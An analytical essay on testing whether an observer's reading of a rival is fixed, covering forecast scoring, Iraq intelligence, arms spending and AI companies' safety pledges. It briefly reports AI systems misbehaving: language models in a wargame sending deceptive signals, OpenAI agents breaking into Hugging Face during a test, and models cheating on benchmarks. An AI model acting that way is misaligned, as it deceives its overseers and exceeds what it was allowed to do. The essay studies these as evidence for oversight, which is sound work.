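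*Quick on the Draw* tested Americans' reactions in a survey experiment. Respondents took the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not take the removal of even a large part as conciliatory.

An open-minded observer might also react more strongly to mobilisation than to withdrawal. Suppose a peaceful state would withdraw troops with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.5, since either could send them back later. A peaceful state would mobilise with probability 0.05 and a hostile one with probability 0.5. An observer who starts with a 0.50 probability that the state is peaceful should raise it to 0.62 after a withdrawal and lower it to 0.09 after a mobilisation. The drop is more than three times as large as the rise.

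The respondents' indifference to the size of the withdrawal is harder to defend. A state planning to attack loses more by removing half its army than by removing a tenth, so the larger withdrawal should be stronger evidence of peaceful aims. The test should therefore include whether an observer responds more to a large concession than to a small one, as well as the comparison between concessions and threats.

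### Scoring forecasts of the rival's behaviour

An observer who keeps predicting more hostility than occurs, and does not correct the error, may have a fixed reading. A researcher can check for this by comparing forecasts the observer made before each event with what happened.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (*forecast* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so the average of *forecast* − *outcome* is needed to show whether forecasts were too high or too low overall. In the following example, a rival does something hostile on 10 of 20 occasions.

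| Analyst | Forecasts of a hostile act | Brier score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 every time | 0.34 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.9 ten times and 0.1 ten times, with half of each group followed by a hostile act | 0.41 | 0 |

Analyst B is less accurate, but only A consistently expects too much hostility. If A sees these results and still forecasts 0.8 for the next 20 occasions, that is better evidence of a fixed reading than the original error.

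In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter examined the Pentagon's published forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces from the 1960s and found that officials had consistently underestimated the Soviet build-up. In 51 forecasts, the actual Soviet force exceeded the middle of the predicted range 49 times and the top of it 42 times. His finding contradicted the common belief that American officials habitually exaggerated these forces and so drove an arms race.

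The answer is different for other periods. In 1960 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but it had only about four ready to launch by then. In the following decade the American estimates were too low, which may have been partly a reaction to the earlier embarrassment. A researcher who scored the estimates from only one of these periods would therefore find either exaggeration or complacency, depending on the period chosen.

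The next correction also went too far. In 1976, after Wohlstetter and others had accused the government of underestimating Moscow, the CIA let a group of outside experts, Team B, challenge its analysts. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it built. By contrast, the CIA concluded in 1983 that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed from 4 or 5 per cent a year in the early 1970s to about 2 per cent. An agency can revise its estimate of a rival's spending without changing its view of the rival's aims, as the CIA's later reading of Gorbachev illustrates.

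The errors in Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts were also not independent. Several forecasts concerned the same force in successive years, so one wrong assumption about how fast Soviet factories worked could have caused many of the errors. More importantly, missile forecasts test beliefs about what a rival can build rather than what it intends. A forecaster can overestimate the output of a peaceful rival's factories or underestimate that of a hostile one's.

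Simulations can collect forecasts of behaviour more directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence in that prediction. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at the same time.

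The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. A researcher can number the options in that order, then subtract the number of the opponent's actual choice from the number predicted. If the average difference is positive over many turns, the model predicted more aggression than occurred. Few governments leave such a complete record of what they expected before each decision.

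Payne also introduced random accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. In one assessment, a model attributed its opponent's mismatched signals to either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former". It did not consider an accident. A government that sees a rival break its word may similarly overlook the possibility that a local commander made a mistake.

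But the game's design encouraged suspicion. The models' memories of an opponent's acts faded over time, except for major betrayals, which stayed prominent. One of the two fictional states had a leader with a high tolerance for risk. And no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure, so a prediction of hostility would often have been accurate rather than a misperception.

The models also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent. An opponent that had learned to expect passivity from GPT-5.2 in open-ended games might have repeatedly underestimated it in games with a deadline. Those errors would all have been in the same direction, but they would have come from outdated experience and might have disappeared after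 a few more turns.

### Asking in advance what would change the assessment

An observer can nearly always explain an event afterwards in a way that preserves an earlier opinion. This is harder if, before anyone knew what the rival would do, the observer wrote down what it would probably do if it were hostile and what it would probably do if it were not.

The answers also have to be consistent with each other. If finding hidden weapons would make an observer more confident that a rival is cheating, a search that finds nothing must make the observer less confident. The drop may be small if the search was unlikely to succeed, but it cannot be zero unless the search had no chance of finding anything.

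American intelligence on Iraq shows what can happen without this discipline. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up under inspection. Iraq hid many of them. That summer it destroyed much of what it had hidden, without telling inspectors or keeping complete records. Until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors left in 1998, and in October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

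UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites by the following March. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later said that those following tips from intelligence agencies had found something at only three sites, and that none of it was related to weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

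A Senate committee reported in 2004 that American analysts had started from a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. They treated ambiguous evidence as confirmation and explained the lack of evidence by Iraq's skill at concealment. This explanation was plausible because Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before. But the analysts had not decided beforehand how many failed searches concealment could explain.

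How much a failed search should lower an analyst's confidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.90 probability that Iraq has weapons, and that each round of inspections has a 0.4 chance of finding them if they exist. After five rounds without a find, the probability that Iraq has weapons falls to 0.41. If the analyst instead thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that each round has only a 0.05 chance of finding them, it falls only to 0.87. Either estimate of that chance might be defensible before the inspections. But an analyst who starts with 0.4 and switches to 0.05 because the inspectors have found nothing is protecting the conclusion that Iraq has weapons.

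Even attempts to comply could look like cheating. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, describes one such attempt, drawing on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials. In 2002 the United States intercepted an Iraqi order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. American analysts took it as an effort to hide weapons, but it was part of an effort to ensure that no remnants of the old programmes would put Iraq in breach of its obligations. The order was consistent with both explanations, and Iraq's record made the hostile one more likely.

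Saddam Hussein also had a reason to preserve some doubt. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran, which had fought a long war with Iraq in the 1980s, to think he might still have the weapons. At the same time, he was trying to persuade the United Nations that he had disarmed. Some of his own generals believed Iraq had chemical weapons until he told them otherwise shortly before the 2003 war.

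American analysts were wrong about the weapons, partly because Saddam had made the truth hard to see. Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that their conclusion was the most plausible one on the evidence they had, and that their main mistake was being too certain of it. His argument is strongest for the estimate of October 2002. By March 2003, several months of inspections had not found the weapons, and asking in advance what evidence would change the analysts' minds would have been most useful then.

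This test can fail if the observer sets a condition that even an innocent rival cannot meet. Washington wanted Iraq to account for all its past weapons, but Iraq had destroyed many of them without adequate records. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraqi documents left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. Iraq might have kept the bombs or had poor records from its war with Iran. An innocent Iraq could have opened every building to inspectors and still failed to prove what had happened to the bombs.

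A rival that knows what would change an observer's view can also meet those conditions without changing its aims. If an AI company promises to trust any competitor with a published safety framework, competitors will soon publish frameworks, whether or not they intend to follow them. The observer can reduce this risk by asking for steps that an insincere rival would be reluctant to take. An observer may also get what it asked for and still not revise its view, as happened with Dulles after the Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty.

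### Inferring belief from spending on protection

A government's spending on protection usually reveals less about its view of a rival than it appears to. An army is harder to hide than an opinion, but protection can be worth buying even against an unlikely danger.

Let *p* be the probability that a rival is hostile, *L* the loss if it is hostile and the actor has no protection, and *c* the cost of protection. Assume that the protection prevents the whole loss. Without it, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the actor pays *c* whatever happens. An actor who wants to minimise expected losses therefore hedges when

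*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*

If *c* is 2 and *L* is 40, the actor hedges whenever *p* exceeds 0.05. An outsider who sees it hedge can conclude only that it thinks the rival is more than 5 per cent likely to be hostile. The actor may be 94 per cent confident that the rival is peaceful and still buy weapons. An arms build-up against a peaceful rival is therefore not enough to show that the actor has misread the rival.

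| Cost of protection (*c*) | Loss without it (*L*) | Hedging shows that *p* is above | Not hedging shows that *p* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Taking a precaution is stronger evidence of fear when it requires a large sacrifice, and refusing one is stronger evidence of trust when it would have required only a small sacrifice. A government that declines to accept a loss of 2 to avoid a possible loss of 40 must think hostility very unlikely, if it weighed the choice this way. During Able Archer in 1983, the Soviet leadership could have approved a limited air alert without expecting an attack, because the alert required a fairly small sacrifice.

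Two changes make the model more realistic. Protection often prevents only part of a loss. If it prevents half, the actor hedges when *p* is above 2 / (0.5 × 40), or 0.10. Protection can also frighten a peaceful rival into arming. If that would do harm *d*, hedging costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average, and the actor should hedge only when

*p* > (*c* + *d*) / (*L* + *d*)

With full protection and *d* at 6, the threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.17. An actor that does not notice the security dilemma leaves *d* out and hedges at 0.05. Two governments with the same opinion of a rival may then spend differently because only one has considered how its weapons look to the rival.

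The size of the nuclear arsenals after the Cold War illustrates the difficulty. Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* reports that the combined American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals fell from a peak of about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018. This reduction of almost 87 per cent is consistent with much less fear on both sides. But keeping 8,000 warheads does not show that either government still expected an attack, because a nuclear war would be so destructive that even a very small chance of one could justify keeping them. In the 1990s the Clinton administration kept warheads in reserve that it could put back on missiles if Russia became hostile again, while paying to help Russia dismantle its weapons.

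Spending can also have little to do with the rival. Armies and manufacturers want contracts, and a government may keep a weapon for prestige or for use against another country. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) disputes the common account that each side's weapons programmes are reactions to the other's. If a programme would have gone ahead whatever the rival did, we can't infer *p* from its budget.

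How a government's spending changes after its rival's conduct changes is more informative than the total it spends, provided that *c* and *L* have stayed about the same. Even then, an unchanged budget is weak evidence of a fixed reading, because the government's estimate of the rival's hostility may have fallen a long way and still be above its threshold.

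## How to check a reading against what the rival does

A reading that never changes may still be correct. An observer who believes a rival is insincere, whatever the evidence, will be right if the rival is insincere. Tests that show a reading is fixed therefore cannot show that it is a misperception. To show that, a researcher needs a dated record of what the observer believed and a separate record of what the rival did, and Holsti's study of Dulles had only the first.

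Researchers can judge an AI developer's conduct without waiting decades for archives to open, but most of the documents come from the developer itself. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, leading developers are disclosing less, and independent tests do not always confirm what the developers report.

### Scoring developers against their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting what the models could do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company earned a point if its own publications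 up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13, and the average was 53. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but the company scores they describe fit only 17.

A zero in this study means the scorers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such content received full marks.

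Two scorers judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and at first agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to vague wording. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they might have done anyway because it is good advertising.

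The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 published frameworks by March, one of them a draft from xAI. By then more companies had signed, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

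METR's list recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project judged whether the company had done everything it promised. A published framework doesn't show whether a company follows it. The promise not to deploy a dangerous system can be tested only when a company finds a risk it cannot reduce, and outsiders may never hear of that. Chinese companies' commitments of December 2024 need a different checklist. They contain no such limits, but Singer notes that they go further on securing data and infrastructure and include a specific promise about open-source models.

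The broadest of these assessments is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

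The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell exactly why OpenAI fell from C+ to C. The company may have behaved worse, but the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new member had joined the panel. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is similarly hard to interpret, because it came in the first edition for which the company did not return the survey. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. No company had promised to do that, so the index partly measures agreement with a policy.

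The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, when OpenAI had the highest grade for risk assessment. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The grade reflected the range of OpenAI's testing fairly well, but not the risk that a test could itself cause harm.

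### Changed policies and delayed releases

Anyone can save a company's safety policy and compare it with later versions. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement.

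An insincere company can easily publish a strict policy, then weaken it before it has any effect. The main consequence is criticism, which a sincere company also faces if it revises an unworkable rule. To distinguish the two, an observer can keep checking the company's conduct against the old policy. If the company still does what the old rule required, the revision probably mattered little, but if it soon releases a model that the old rule would have stopped, the revision is much stronger evidence of a change in aims. The observer still has to consider whether the old rule was a good one.

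A delayed release costs more, because the company loses sales and may lose its place in the market. But a company can fake a delay while losing almost nothing, by announcing a late date for a model that was never going to be ready sooner. A company that does delay a release can still use the model internally, which preserves much of the model's value in a race to build the next one.

Governments forced some of the delays of 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. An observer who counted only the days of delay would credit both companies with restraint that the government had imposed.

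OpenAI appears to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily. But Zvi was already discussing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned. OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly or released much the same model under a new number. To tell which, an outsider would need results for both models on the test GPT-6.1 failed.

### Incident reports and outside evaluators

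A company that wants to look open can report minor incidents, or serious ones that the victims have already discovered, and lose little by it. It loses much more by reporting a serious incident that nobody else would have found. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that is true, the number of publicly known incidents can be a very poor measure of the number that occur.

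Counting reports can make a more honest company look worse. If two companies each have 40 incidents in a year, and one reports 20 while the other reports 2, the first looks ten times as dangerous. An observer should therefore look for incidents that came to light in some other way, such as through a victim or a court case, and check whether the company had reported them first.

Evaluators inside a company can see some of what the company leaves out of its reports. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the four organizations would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six worked at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine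 their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

The terms fell short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a team and choose which employees the team talks to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached a similar conclusion while praising the choice of evaluators. He noticed that OpenAI cited its commitments under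 the White House accord but not Altman's stronger pledge.

A company could imitate openness by admitting respected evaluators for a short time and steering them towards its strongest work. This takes some staff time and risks leaks, but it becomes much harder if the evaluators can choose what to examine and can publish without permission. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which makes it harder to pass off a staged inspection as a full one. Evaluators also need enough time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, and left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

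### Computing and electricity

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Its electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does, but is a much weaker guide to the purpose, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

A company that says it has paused training could make the claim more convincing by leaving its chips idle, but idling 100,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each would cost $144 million over 30 days. An honest company would probably use the chips to serve customers instead, and its electricity use would hardly fall. Steady electricity use is therefore weak evidence that a company has broken a promise to pause. A company could also train secretly at several smaller sites, though the work would be slower and more complicated. Observers can learn more from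 construction. If a developer promises to slow down for years but keeps building sites far larger than its customers need, it is at least preserving the option to speed up.

### Verifying an agreement

Inspectors checking an AI agreement between states would have to establish that the systems a state has declared lack the forbidden abilities or will refuse to use them, and that the state has no undeclared systems. Patell and Guest take these two requirements from Baker and colleagues (2025).

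Inspectors checking a rival's model have to examine it without learning how to build one. They also need assurance that nobody changes it afterwards, because anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing across a whole country. Iraq faced a similar difficulty before the 2003 war. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce agreed limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

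*Demonstrating Restraint* also examines what rivals could learn from an American promise not to use overwhelming power against them. In the paper's basic model, even an aggressive America would make the promise, and would keep it if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. The rival would then be safe without having learned anything about American intentions. But AI could make the United States so rich and powerful that penalties which look enormous today would seem trivial.

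Patell and Guest suggest several steps that need no new technology. The government could ensure that the documents defining how AI systems should behave include respect for other countries' sovereignty, give Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. An aggressive government could adopt all of these steps and reverse them later, but repealing a law takes longer and is easier to notice than editing a document, so a law would give rivals more warning. Some steps could also backfire. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons to sound more restrained, rivals might infer that it had discovered something new.

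Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would give other countries physical leverage over the United States. It could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if America attacked. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy has struck first, or arrange for its own military data centres to shut down if it launched a first strike. An aggressive state would find these measures hard to imitate, because they would limit what it could do. But it might retake the chips by force, build other weapons without the restriction or deceive the sensors. An enemy might also trigger the shutdown with false evidence. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

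### One pledge followed for a year

Suppose a government agency is watching a foreign AI company that has promised outside tests of every new model before release. The agency considers the company sincere if it would delay a release rather than skip the tests. In January the agency puts the probability that the company is sincere at 0.30. It also writes down how likely each of five events would be if the company were sincere and if it were not, then records which events happen. All the figures are invented.

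| By | Event | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Happened? | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The company names its evaluators and publishes their terms | 0.85 | 0.60 | Yes | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| May | They get 30 days with the new flagship model before release | 0.80 | 0.30 | Yes | 2.67 | 0.62 |
| August | The company releases another model without outside tests | 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.24 |
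| October | The evaluators publish a report that includes what they could not see | 0.80 | 0.60 | No | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| December | The company delays a release by six weeks, citing a test result, with no incident or legal order | 0.30 | 0.05 | Yes | 6.00 | 0.49 |

The October ratio comes from the chances that no report would appear, which were 0.20 for a sincere company and 0.40 for an insincere one. A company that has hired evaluators will probably let them start work, so the agency assumed the March event had happened when it chose its figures for May.

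In August the company called the untested model a minor update that the pledge did not cover. The agency had not defined "new model" in January, so it had to decide afterwards whether to count the release. It decided to count it, but a more careful definition would have prevented the argument.

In its official December assessment, the agency calls the pledge mostly for show and puts the probability that it is sincere at 0.15, well below the 0.49 in its own log. It attributes the six-week delay to a chip shortage. If a shortage would have delayed a sincere and an insincere company equally, the December ratio is 1 and the log stays at 0.14, almost the same as the official figure. The disagreement is therefore about why the company delayed, which the agency can investigate by asking the evaluators whether they found a problem and checking whether the company's other projects were also short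 of chips.

If the test result did cause the delay, the official assessment is too suspicious by the agency's own standard. That would not prove the agency misperceived the company, because a probability of 0.49 means the company is about as likely to be sincere as not. The agency could learn more by checking its judgements of many pledges. If it gives each of 20 companies a 0.15 probability of keeping its pledge, about three should keep theirs. If ten do, the agency has been judging them too harshly.

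### When the rival knows the indicators

A rival that knows what observers measure can improve its scores without changing much else. The Future of Life Institute publishes the indicators for its AI Safety Index and keeps most of them the same from one edition to the next. It wants companies to respond to the pressure the index puts on their reputations. But a company could raise its grade without making any model safer, by answering the institute's survey, publishing a better whistleblowing policy and describing its models' intended behaviour more fully.

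Paperwork gives a developer less control over outside tests of its released models. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, and says it pays for its public evaluations itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can train their models to pass public tests, but an observer can guard against this by keeping some tests secret. If a developer's cheating rate falls from 40 to 5 per cent on the public tests but only to 35 per cent on the secret ones, it has probably trained its model for the public ones.

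If an observer kept every indicator secret, a sincere rival could not find out what would reassure the observer. The observer can instead publish the indicators that are hard to fake and keep the others secret.
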